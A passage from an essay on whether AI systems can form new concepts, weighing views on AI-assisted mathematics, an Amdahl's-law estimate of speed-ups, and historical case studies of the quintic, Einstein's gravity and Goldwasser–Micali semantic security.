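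This argument removes an objection in principle, but it gives no reason to think that current models choose the right combinations, so the problem of too many definitions remains. Masley's own doubt is that training rewards a model for keeping to human concepts. This is true when a model learns to predict human text, but much less true of reinforcement learning, which rewards any route that reaches a correct answer. Asvin G. adds that a language model's concepts stay fixed while it works on a problem, so it cannot do what Euler did with the bridges. But a model can write a definition into its working and use it later in the same attempt, even though its network does not change. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a relevant experiment, which is to train a model only on the mathematics known at some past date and compare its discoveries with what people found next.

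### What a machine mathematician would have to do

Barkeshli and colleagues also set out ten requirements for a system that discovers mathematics by itself:

1. It works in a language open enough to express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs that others can verify.
3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it already knows.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
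5. It proposes new definitions.
6. It picks out a few of its proposals as especially interesting, and these count as its discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for the choice, which may be a score and need not be in words.
8. It can produce a research programme, which takes a sense of what is within reach and the taste to judge it.
9. Independent tests, including human judgement, support its choices.
10. When it adds its discoveries to its knowledge and starts again, it goes on making new ones without limit.

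A discovery only has to be new to the system, so rediscovering what people already know would count. Current provers clearly meet the demand for verifiable proofs, but it is disputed whether current systems meet the demands for definitions, selection and a research programme. Barkeshli and colleagues asked three AI models to grade five existing discovery programs, and none of the fifteen grades for a research programme was a full pass. Grades from AI models are weak evidence, but Barkeshli and colleagues also wrote that no program was known to have met the demand for endless new discoveries.

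They also wrote, in the spring of 2026, that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where a program searches a space that people have laid out. Their two final tests of discovery were solving an open problem, such as a famous conjecture, and finding a concept that helps to solve one or that opens new directions and comes into frequent use. AI systems have since passed the first test many times. Whether any has passed the second depends on what mathematicians do with the new proofs, and few have had time to do anything with them.

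### The record of missed forecasts

Those who expect AI to pass the second test too often point to how badly people have misjudged it so far. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists the verdicts on AI in mathematics year by year. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving Erdős problems, though perhaps only ones that nobody had tried. Then a model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

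Patel also changed his own forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human experts, at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His view is useful evidence because he used to argue the other side. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he recalled spending a year and a half arguing that models lack basic abilities to learn. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told Patel in September, "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI."

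One of the missed forecasts is closely related to forming concepts. Two years before the essay, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that knew so much in so many fields did not connect ideas and make discoveries. Models now do this routinely in mathematics, which is a good reason to distrust any claim that AI will never form concepts, especially one that rests only on what AI has not yet done.

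The record of AI beating forecasts is a weaker reason to expect new concepts from AI soon, because nearly all the forecasts on the list were about stated problems. People underestimated how fast AI would improve at those, but the sceptics doubt its progress on work that no checker can score. Forecasters who know this record still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted two weeks after his essay, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

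Patel concedes that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics where checking is easy, and he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. He answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that in AI research, unlike mathematics, solving well-defined problems is most of what matters. He may be right about AI research, but his argument is that AI can make progress without new concepts, which doesn't support the claim that it has begun to form them.

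## The view that AI can speed up concept formation indirectly, or do without it

Patel's answer to Ord would hold even if AI never formed a concept, and so would two other positions. Some mathematicians expect people to form concepts faster once AI does the rest of the work. Asvin G. suggests that machines may need fewer concepts than people do.

### People formulate and AI does the rest

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, divides mathematical work between people, who choose and reformulate the problem, create concepts and organise the theory, and AI tools, which search the literature, look for counterexamples, compute, and repair proofs. Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, would judge a paper only by what standard AI tools could not reproduce.

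Whether this arrangement speeds up concept formation depends on how people arrive at good definitions. In *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, contrasts a proof with a "motivated explanation". A proof starts from definitions and must be correct throughout, whereas a motivated explanation may hold back a definition until the problem it addresses is clear, and it often helps to start from an idea that is slightly wrong. One version starts with a simple solution that fails, finds where it fails, repairs it and looks for the next fault, much as Lakatos's pupils do. This suggests that AI could save time by looking for the faults while people supply the rough ideas and the repairs.

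A program set in 1758 to search for solids that break Euler's formula would probably have found the picture frame within a day, whereas mathematicians took until about 1812. A program can similarly show within hours that nothing fits a new definition, that the definition leaves out the examples it was meant for, or that the theorem it was meant to support is false. But it cannot show so quickly that a definition leads nowhere, and Jonquières's rule about planes might have passed all of these tests.

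AI can also show people where a concept may be missing. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that detected an unnoticed connection between the algebraic and geometric properties of knots. The system did not prove the connection, but mathematicians turned it into a theorem.

Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, describes this division of labour in practice in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. Idrissi asks models for counterexamples and proofs, gives any promising argument to two or three other models to attack, and then reads it critically. This has let Idrissi return to years of notes on ideas that looked interesting "for later". Idrissi has seen little sign that the models can build a theory over time or decide which results to organise a paper around.

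Some expect the division to last because of what happened with earlier tools. Wolfram (2026), in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, recalls that when his company released Mathematica in 1988, people similarly predicted that machines would make mathematics pointless. Mathematica took over tasks such as symbolic integration, and people used it to do more advanced mathematics. Wolfram thinks great mathematics is defined above all by its questions, which people choose using their imagination. The precedent is good evidence that automating one part of mathematics need not make the rest pointless. It is weaker evidence about who will choose the questions, because language models, unlike Mathematica, can suggest them.

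Sanderson doubts that people will keep all the work now left to them. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Grant Sanderson*, he said he used to expect mathematicians to become explainers of AI proofs, but now suspects that AI will explain them better than most people could.

### How much faster the whole would go

Suppose formulation takes a share *f* of the time on a project and AI makes everything else *s* times faster. The project now takes *f* + (1 − *f*)/*s* of its original time, so the overall speed-up is

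1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers with many processors, where some steps must run one after another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to people working with AI, replacing *f* with the share of decisions that the AI cannot predict.

A value of 100 for *s* is generous but not absurd. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour. If that result would have taken a person 100 hours (two and a half working weeks), *s* is 100. The table applies this value to projects that used to take 100 weeks.

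| Project | Weeks on formulation | Weeks on everything else | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.5, before AI | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Everything else 100 times faster | 50 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Formulation also takes half as long | 25 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| *f* = 0.2, before AI | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| Everything else 100 times faster | 20 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Formulation also takes half as long | 10 | 0.8 | 9.3 |

Once AI is this fast, making it faster barely shortens the project. Raising *s* from 100 to 1,000 in the first project improves the speed-up from 1.98 to just under 2, and no value of *s* can raise it above 1/*f*. Halving the time for formulation would nearly double the speed-up. Projects that consist mostly of formulation gain least. Bessis's theorem in Garside theory had an easy proof once he had the definitions, so *f* may have been about 0.9, which would give a speed-up of only 1.1.

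The gain therefore depends mainly on how much time easier testing saves in formulation, which nobody has measured. The assumed halving is a guess. Liang's simulations also rest on an assumption, that automatic checking can remove up to 80% of the human effort on new decisions. An 80% cut would raise the first project's speed-up to 9.5.

The history of the polyhedra suggests a smaller effect. About 54 years passed between Euler's paper and Lhuilier's publication of the frame, a counterexample. Another 83 passed before Poincaré defined homology, although people already knew that something was wrong. Finding the counterexample at once would have saved at most 54 of the 137 years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. This figure is crude, because few people were working on the problem for most of that time and faster proofs might have shortened the later period too.

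### What the formula leaves out

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed split between the two kinds of work. In mathematics, formulation and proving affect each other. Someone who leaves the proving to AI may never notice a failed step like the one that led to the concept "simple". If formulation then took 75 weeks instead of 50, the speed-up in the first project would fall from 2.0 to 1.3.

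The formula also counts checking as part of the work that AI speeds up. Idrissi finds that an AI can surround a single mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and that finding the mistake takes expertise. If 10 of the 50 weeks were human checking that AI could not shorten, the speed-up would be 1.7. Formal proof removes much of this work, but someone must still check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

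Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, makes a similar calculation and then warns that real work does not proceed in a single sequence. People can try several formulations at once, and they can use the time saved to attempt more. Liang mentions Gustafson's law, which measures how much work fits into the same time instead of how soon the same work ends. Someone who still spends 50 weeks of every 100 on formulation could use AI in the other 50 to do work that used to take 5,000 weeks.

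The value of that extra output is open to question. Idrissi writes that a hundred times more theorems would not automatically make mathematical life a hundred times better, and Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, raise a similar doubt about science in general. The value depends partly on what counts as progress. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts a "checklist" model, in which progress means proving major problems already listed, with a "generative encounter" model, in which mathematics is open-ended and its direction depends on human purposes and experience. Under the checklist model, people have already done most of the formulating, so *f* is close to 0 and the speed-up could approach *s*, whereas under the generative encounter model people go on formulating and *f* stays large.

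The formula also counts time only until a project ends, when people may not yet know whether its concepts are any good. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. He considers the last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the least open to AI. That stage includes restating a result in its natural generality and connecting it to related results, so it is partly concept formation.

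New concepts can take a long time to form. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson traces group theory from Lagrange's question about symmetry in equations to Jordan's systematic treatment about a century later. In between, the academy rejected Galois's papers, and decades passed after his death before others made his ideas clear. Faster proofs would not have helped much, because the delay was largely in recognising that the ideas were worth pursuing.

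### Fewer concepts and more computation

Asvin G. doubts that machines need to form concepts as people do. He writes that "human mathematics is concept-heavy precisely because human computation is weak". Like Bessis, he thinks people build concepts because they handle long proofs badly. A solver with more computing power might use fewer concepts and search longer.

His example is the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof uses Euler's formula:

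1. Replace each country with a point and join neighbouring points with lines. Add further lines until every face is a triangle. This can only make colouring harder.
2. Each face now has three edges and each edge borders two faces, so 3F = 2E. Combined with V − E + F = 2, this gives 2E = 6V − 12. The average point therefore has fewer than six neighbours.
3. Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and take the smallest. It cannot contain a point with three neighbours, since one could remove the point, colour the rest with four colours, and put the point back in a colour its neighbours lack. Mathematicians call a pattern that the smallest counterexample cannot contain *reducible*.
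4. A point with four neighbours is also reducible, after some recolouring. Alfred Kempe thought in 1879 that he had dealt with five neighbours as well, but Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later.
5. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the point with five neighbours by a list of 1,482 larger patterns. They proved that every such map contains at least one of them, and a computer took over a thousand hours to check that all are reducible.

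To prove that the patterns are unavoidable, Appel and Haken gave each point a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours. By step 2, the scores add up to 12 however large the map is. They then moved the scores between nearby points by fixed rules, and wherever a positive score remains, one of the patterns must be close by.

A 1997 proof reduced the list to 633 patterns, but every correct proof so far has needed a computer. Asvin G. recalls that mathematicians accepted the first proof grudgingly, though they did not doubt the computer's accuracy. He takes this as a sign that their preference for concepts reflects human limits.

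The example supports a weaker claim than the one he draws from it. Duede points out that the computer did not check every colouring of every map, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many maps. Reducibility and the moving scores first made the problem finite. The newest proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), shows that maps contain many separate reducible patterns, not just one. It uses more than 8,200 patterns and leaves more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods to consider. A computer checking a billion billion of these every second would need about 40,000 years. Inoue and colleagues therefore designed a way to group the neighbourhoods, and 256 processor cores finished the checks in a couple of hours. Computation made up for the lack of concepts that might have shortened the list to a handful, but it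 did not replace the ideas that made the list possible.

The same distinction applies to Königsberg. A computer could settle the puzzle in an instant by trying all 5,040 orders of crossing the seven bridges, although Asvin G. presents it as one that no search through routes could settle. Euler's idea of counting the bridges at each area is necessary only to answer the question for every city at once. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes uses both approaches, with theory for the large numbers and a computer check of the cases below about 10²⁷.

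Extra computing power also helps less than one might expect. If each step of a proof has 100 possible choices, a machine that searches a million times faster than a person can search only three steps further, because 100³ is a million. Longer proofs require either better guesses about which steps to try or concepts that shorten the proof. AI systems learned both largely from people. Tao notes that the models' training data includes the standard theories that mathematicians have built and rebuilt over centuries. An AI proof that contains few new concepts may therefore still depend on many existing ones.

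Proofs without new concepts may still help people form concepts later. Sanderson observes that searching for new mathematics mostly means being wrong, so it helps to know that an argument is correct while struggling to understand it. He cites the precedent of forcing, a method for showing that some questions about infinity have no answer within the usual axioms. Mathematicians had proofs that used forcing long before they had a good explanation of it, and Timothy Chow called explaining it an unsolved expository problem. The 17-million-line Riemann proof could help in a similar way, though its length makes it much harder to understand.

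### Fields without proofs

A proof covers every case, so it is just as reliable without new concepts. A scientific prediction rests only on observed cases, so doing without new concepts may work for predicting cases like those but fail for new kinds of cases.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that had learned to predict planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. Newton's concept of force, by contrast, explained the same orbits and also applied to much else.

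A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), found that the failure depended on the set-up. A transformer that was given only the last two positions learned a Newtonian model, since predicting the next position with Newton's laws requires two successive ones. The model did not output the equations, so the researchers had to look inside the network to find the force. This is evidence that a network can capture such a concept, but someone who already knew the concept had chosen the two positions and knew what to look for.

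Asvin G. uses germ theory to show what a good concept does, but the example counts against his trade-off between concepts and computation. Before germ theory, a patient's failure to recover told the doctor almost nothing about the cause. Afterwards, a doctor could ask separately whether a bacterium was present, whether a drug killed it in a dish and whether the patient's immune system was responding. These concepts did more than shorten a search. More computation would not have replaced them, because without them nobody would have known what to measure. The same may be true of conceptual alignment research, the part of alignment work that rests on argument and definition, which some people hope to hand to AI.

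Trials also take longer outside mathematics. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that in pure mathematics the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive checks can all exist inside a computer, while many other fields need an experiment or an instrument. Formal and theoretical fields may therefore speed up first, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). In biomedicine, *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives upper estimates of about 100-fold acceleration for thinking tasks and 25-fold for physical ones. A prover loses a fraction of a second on a wrong guess, but a laboratory can lose months, so a concept that rules out bad guesses in advance is worth more in the laboratory, even if AI reasons very quickly.

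## Three historical problems that had to be restated before they could be solved

Each of these views depends on a guess about why concepts form slowly. Sceptics think coming up with the idea is the hard part. People who treat concept formation as a search blame the number of candidate concepts. People who expect AI to help indirectly think much of the delay comes from the proofs, counterexamples and calculations around the idea. The dates of past discoveries give a rough check on these guesses.

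Good records survive for the quintic equation, Einstein's theory of gravity and the definition of secure encryption. In all three cases people worked for years on a question that had no good answer, and progress came after somebody replaced it. The time divides into four steps:

- **Noticing** lasts until somebody has good reason to think the old question is at fault.
- **Proposing** lasts until somebody writes down a better one.
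- **Testing** lasts until a proof, calculation or observation shows that the new question or concept works.
- **Uptake** lasts until other people build on it.

The steps overlap, so the boundaries between them are partly a matter of judgement.

### The quintic equation

By the middle of the 16th century, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations of degree two, three and four. These formulas solve an equation "by radicals", meaning that they use only its coefficients, the four operations of arithmetic and the extraction of roots. The obvious next task was to find one for degree five, the quintic. According to Rice (2025), in *Abel Answers*, the search lasted well over 200 years. It had little practical urgency, because anyone who needed a numerical solution to a particular quintic could easily find one, as Derbyshire (2006) notes in *Unknown Quantity*. Euler tried to find a formula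 in 1732 and again 30 years later.

No formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation, but people had tried to find one without asking whether it existed. Sørensen (2010) writes in *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel* that asking whether a formula existed would have seemed futile to mathematicians only a few generations before Abel answered the question.

Joseph-Louis Lagrange found the first good reason for doubt in 1770 by asking why the older formulas worked. Suppose a quadratic equation has roots *a* and *b*. Its coefficients give their sum *s* and product *p*. Swapping the roots changes the sign of *a* − *b* but not the value of (*a* − *b*)², which equals *s*² − 4*p*. One square root therefore gives *a* − *b*, which together with *s* gives both roots.

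Lagrange's general method was to rearrange the roots in every possible way and count the different values that an expression takes. If it takes *k* values, they are the solutions of an equation of degree *k* whose coefficients one can calculate. Garsia (2022), in *Galoisian Galois Theory*, reconstructs how this explains the known formulas:

1. For a cubic with roots *a*, *b* and *c*, take *t* = *a* + ω*b* + ω²*c*, where ω is a complex number with ω³ = 1. The six arrangements of the roots give six values of *t*. But moving every root one place along only multiplies *t* by ω or ω², which makes no difference to *t*³. So *t*³ takes two values, and a quadratic equation gives them.
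2. For a quartic with roots *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the expression *ab* + *cd* takes only three values in 24 arrangements: *ab* + *cd*, *ac* + *bd* and *ad* + *bc*. The quartic therefore reduces to a cubic, as Hollings (2020) shows in *The 19th-century beginnings of ‘modern algebra’*.
3. For a quintic there are 120 arrangements. Lagrange wanted an expression with fewer than five values, or one with five values that a single fifth root would give. Expressions with two values exist, but they do not reduce the problem far enough. The best he could otherwise find had six values, which meant solving an equation of degree six to solve one of degree five.

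He stopped there and wrote that he had not tried every possibility, that the search took a lot of time, and that he was looking for something "whose existence is very much in doubt".

A computer would have helped Lagrange less than one might think, because there are infinitely many expressions in five roots and a program that tried them one by one would never finish. The search becomes finite once one knows that the rearrangements that leave an expression unchanged form a closed set, meaning that doing any two of them in a row gives another member of the set. Five roots can be rearranged in 120 ways, and the number of values an expression takes is 120 divided by the size of its closed set. An expression with three values therefore needs a closed set of 40 rearrangements, and one with four values needs a closed set of 30. There are only 156 closed sets for five roots, which a computer can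 list quickly, and none has 40 or 30 members. MacTutor's *The development of group theory* points out that Lagrange never combined his rearrangements, so he lacked this idea.

The Italian mathematician Paolo Ruffini did combine them. In 1799 he published a long proof that no general formula for the quintic exists, and MacTutor's *Paolo Ruffini* credits him with showing that the closed sets Lagrange would have needed do not exist. His proof had one gap, which was the assumption that every root extracted in a solution can be written in terms of the equation's own roots, using ordinary arithmetic. He sent the book to Lagrange in 1801, heard nothing, and sent a second copy. He reworked the proof several times over the next 14 years but got almost no response until Augustin-Louis Cauchy wrote to him in 1821, a few months before Ruffini died. Niels Henrik Abel, a Norwegian in his early twenties,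 gave the first accepted proof in 1824.

Today's provers would have shortened these 25 years more than any other part of the story. "Prove that no such formula exists" is a stated problem, and a program that checked Ruffini's proof would have found the gap at once, though it is less clear that anybody would have cared. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that two ancient construction problems, doubling a cube and trisecting an angle, are impossible with ruler and compass. His contemporaries overlooked the proof, largely because they attached little importance to impossibility results.

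Aggarwal and colleagues cite the quintic as a problem whose solution required new definitions, including that of a group acting on the roots. The order of events does not quite support them. *Abel-Ruffini's Theorem* (2020) notes that neither Ruffini nor Abel used the methods of Évariste Galois, the French mathematician who first worked with groups in something like the modern sense. Skopenkov's *A short elementary proof of the insolvability of the equation* (2015) even proves the theorem without the word "group", though removing what the proof did not need from later expositions is much easier than finding a proof in 1799. Still, the old problem was solved by changing the question from how to find a formula to whether one exists, with the help of Lagrange's idea of rearranging roots. Galois used groups to answer a further question, which Abel had begun to study, about which equations can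 be solved by radicals.

In 1831, Galois answered by attaching a group to each equation. Brunk's *The development of Galois theory* quotes his definition. The group consists of rearrangements of the roots, chosen so that an expression in the roots has a rationally calculable value exactly when the group leaves that value unchanged. Extracting a root can at best replace the group with a smaller normal subgroup, and the equation can be solved this way exactly when such steps reduce the group to a single element. For the general cubic, the group sizes are 6, 3 and 1, which correspond to a square root and then a cube root. For the quartic, they are 24, 12, 4, 2 and 1. For the quintic, they are 120 and 60. The steps stop there because the group of 60 has no smaller normal subgroup except the trivial one.

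This also determines whether radicals can express the roots of a particular equation, which Abel's theorem about the general formula did not do as stated. The equation *x*⁵ = 2 has a group of 20 rearrangements, which shrinks to 10, 5 and 1. The group of *x*⁵ − 4*x* + 2 = 0 contains all 120 rearrangements and cannot be shrunk to 1 in this way, so radicals cannot express the equation's roots.

Other mathematicians were slow to take up the idea. According to Hollings, Galois withdrew a first version of his work from the French Academy in January 1830 on Cauchy's advice, a second went missing after Joseph Fourier died, and the Academy rejected a third in July 1831 on Siméon Denis Poisson's advice. Galois died in a duel the next year, aged 20. Joseph Liouville published the papers in 1846, but according to MacTutor, neither he nor Joseph Serret, who wrote about them soon afterwards, saw that the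 group concept was what mattered. Camille Jordan had clearly seen this by 1870.

Brunk's explanation is that readers hoped the papers would give them a practical way to decide whether a given equation was solvable. Galois's criterion was useless for this, since one had to know the roots first, but people were still judging the new concept by the old question. Arthur Cayley's general definition of a group, published in 1854 when the only known groups were groups of rearrangements, also had little effect until he returned to it in 1878.

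AI might have shortened part of this delay. Brunk says Galois gave insufficient proofs and used unsuitable terminology. A system that filled in the steps could have made the manuscript readable in 1831. But Liouville understood the papers well enough to edit them without seeing what was important in them.

### Gravity

In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, whether two events happen at the same instant depends on how the observer is moving, so the two theories could not both be right. The natural question was which law of force, compatible with special relativity, should replace Newton's, but this question was flawed because it treated gravity as a force acting within a fixed space and time.

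The clue that changed the question, the equality of two kinds of mass, had been available for centuries. A body's inertial mass *m*ᵢ measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass *m*ₘ measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's laws give *m*ᵢ*a* = *m*ₘ*g* for a falling body, so all bodies fall with the same acceleration only if the two masses are equal. Experiments had confirmed the equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain it.

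In 1907, while writing a commissioned review of relativity, Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof feels no weight. Conversely, a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space sees all dropped objects "fall" at the same rate, just as on Earth. Einstein proposed that over small regions gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent, which made the equality of inertial and gravitational mass a principle instead of a coincidence. Gravity must therefore bend light, because a beam crossing an accelerating box follows a curve relative to the walls. By 1912 Einstein had concluded that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces. The question was now how matter curves space and time, with falling bodies following the straightest available paths.

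In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this history to argue that language models cannot make such a step. In his view, an AI might well have noticed the conflict between the two theories, since AI is well suited to finding inconsistencies in published work, and it could have derived the equations from Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks it could not have come up with the equivalence principle, because Newton's law was so accurate that there was almost no error to learn from, and because Einstein reached the principle by imagining physical sensations.

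The first reason is a good one against methods that learn only by fitting data. The second is weaker, because the principle might be reachable without imagining a fall, as Einstein did. For example, one could list the unexplained coincidences in Newtonian physics and ask what would follow if each were a law. Nobody knows whether a model could do this, and it is hard to test with today's models because their training data contains the answer.

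In Zurich, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann looked for equations for the metric, a set of ten numbers at each point from which one calculates distances and times. *The Challenge of Editing Einstein's Scientific Manuscripts* describes how Einstein tested one candidate after another against his requirements in his notebook from 1912 and 1913. He rejected equations that he would publish in November 1915. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) adds that the notebook gives no explanations, so historians have to guess at some of his reasoning.

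Einstein rejected the right equations partly because of a mistake about weak gravity. Any new theory of gravity has to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and motion is slow. Einstein expected that in this case only one of the ten numbers, the one that governs clocks, would vary from place to place. The right equations also make the numbers that govern distances vary, so he thought they failed. But this extra variation hardly affects slow bodies, so the equations still give Newton's law, as Einstein explained to a friend in December 1915. A program that solved these equations for a weak field and calculated the path of a slow planet would have shown the mistake in 1913.

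Einstein and Grossmann instead published a theory with less natural equations. Later that year Einstein convinced himself that no equations valid in all coordinate systems could work. In an empty region of space, he argued, such equations would allow different values of the metric at the same points even if all the matter outside stayed the same, so matter would not determine gravity. The argument fails because a point of space has no identity apart from what happens there, so the supposedly different solutions describe the same physical situation. Zahavy describes these years as a mechanical search that resembles what AI already does well. That description fits the mistake about weak fields, but the argument about empty space contained no error in calculation, and faster computation would not have exposed its flaw.

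Mercury's orbit supplied a test. The planet's closest point to the Sun moves forward slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In modern notation, general relativity predicts an extra advance per orbit of

6π(*GM*/*ch*)²,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light and *h* twice the area that the planet's path sweeps out per unit of time. The 1913 theory gives 5/12 of this, or 18 seconds per century. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso worked this out in June 1913. They first got 1,821 seconds, next to which Einstein wrote "independently checked". They had made the Sun ten times too heavy, and since *M* is squared, the answer was 100 times too large.

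The correct 18 seconds was less than half of what the theory needed. Einstein did not publish the result and kept working on the theory for more than two years. Janssen and Renn think this was reasonable, because a theory that explains part of an anomaly is disappointing but not refuted. So a faster test alone would not have changed his mind. He counted the 18 seconds against the theory in November 1915, when he was already dissatisfied with it for other reasons.

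Einstein then published four papers in four weeks. The third, on 18 November, accounted for the full 43 seconds in Mercury's orbit, and the last, on 25 November, contained the final equations. The Mercury calculation took only days because he had done a similar one before. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) calls the two methods virtually identical, although Janssen and Renn also find important differences.

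The mathematician David Hilbert derived the equations at almost the same time. He learned the requirements when he heard Einstein lecture in Göttingen that summer, and then needed about five months. His derivation is the best evidence in this case of what a strong prover could have done. Einstein spent roughly eight years on the whole problem, and only the last three were mostly about finding the equations.

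Outside confirmation came in 1919, when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during a solar eclipse. Reasoning could not have sped up this test, because it depended on the eclipse. Precise tests began only in the 1950s.

### Secure encryption

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a definition of perfect secrecy. An eavesdropper sees an encrypted message *c* and wants to learn the original *m*. The system is perfectly secret if

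P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*)

for every *m* and *c*, so that seeing *c* does not change the probability of any message. Flipping a coin to decide whether to reverse a yes-or-no answer achieves this, provided that the receiver knows how the coin fell and nobody uses the same flip twice.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, an eavesdropper could decrypt *c* with each of them and rule out every message that never appeared. A long message therefore needs an equally long secret key, which sender and receiver must share beforehand. Shannon knew that practical ciphers did not achieve perfect secrecy and discussed the work needed to break them, but he gave no comparable definition of security for them.

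Cryptographers used to ask how two people who share a secret can hide a message from someone with unlimited computing power. That question didn't cover computer networks, where strangers wanted to communicate without already sharing a secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed that each person publish one key for encrypting and keep another private for decrypting. This makes perfect secrecy impossible, because someone with unlimited computing power could encrypt every possible message with the public key and see which result matches the intercepted one. Cryptographers therefore had to redefine security to mean that an eavesdropper doesn't have enough time to break the encryption.

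Once people had stated the problem of finding such a system, they solved it quickly. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one, RSA, in 1977. Rivest and Shamir proposed schemes and Adleman broke them until one survived. At GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, James Ellis had shown in secret by 1970 that public keys were possible, but for about three years his colleagues failed to find a workable scheme. Then Clifford Cocks, a newcomer trained in number theory, heard the problem described and found what is essentially RSA in an evening. AI systems that propose and attack many schemes would probably have cut the time for this work to very little.

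RSA in its original form has a serious weakness. In a toy version with the public key (33, 3), encryption means cubing a number and taking the remainder after division by 33. If 2 stands for "yes" and 3 for "no", the encrypted forms are 8 and 27. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and suspects that the message is "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which one matches. Using numbers with hundreds of digits doesn't prevent this, because the eavesdropper never needs the private key. The attack works on any public-key scheme that is deterministic, meaning that it always encrypts the same message in the same way, if the list of likely messages is short.

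Information can also leak without anyone guessing the message. In 1979 the inventors of RSA proposed a protocol for playing poker over the telephone, in which players encrypted each card's number by raising it to a secret odd power and taking the remainder after division by a prime. Richard Lipton pointed out that this preserves whether the number is a square in this arithmetic, so a player could learn something about a face-down card without decrypting it.

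In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali changed the question about encryption from whether an eavesdropper could recover the message to whether they could learn anything about it. Their definition, semantic security, adapts Shannon's perfect secrecy to eavesdroppers with limited computing time. It requires that anything someone can efficiently compute about a message from its encrypted form, they could also compute almost as well without it.

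They also gave a version that is easier to check. An eavesdropper chooses two messages, receives the encrypted form of one of them at random, and guesses which it is. The system is secure if no efficient method of guessing is right noticeably more than half the time, meaning that as the key length *k* grows, the advantage over one half eventually falls below 1/*k*ⁿ for every *n*. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to be random, because with a deterministic system the eavesdropper could always identify the message by encrypting both and comparing.

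Goldwasser and Micali's own system encrypts one yes-or-no answer at a time. In a toy version the public key is the pair 21 and 5:

1. To send "no", pick a random number that shares no factor with 21, square it, and send the remainder after division by 21. The result is 1, 4 or 16.
2. To send "yes", do the same but multiply by 5 before taking the remainder. The result is 5, 17 or 20.
3. The receiver knows that 21 = 3 × 7 and divides by 3. A remainder of 1 means "no" and a remainder of 2 means "yes".

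If 21 is replaced with a large enough number, each answer has so many encrypted forms that comparing is useless. Goldwasser and Micali proved that the system meets their definition if telling the two kinds of number apart is hard for anyone who does not know the factors.

The proof came with the definition, so testing took almost no time. Adoption took longer, partly because the system encrypted each bit as a number hundreds of digits long. By the early 1990s, the standard for RSA included random padding, and in 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published an efficient padding method with an argument for its security. Cryptographers had meanwhile strengthened the definition to cover attackers who can get other messages decrypted.

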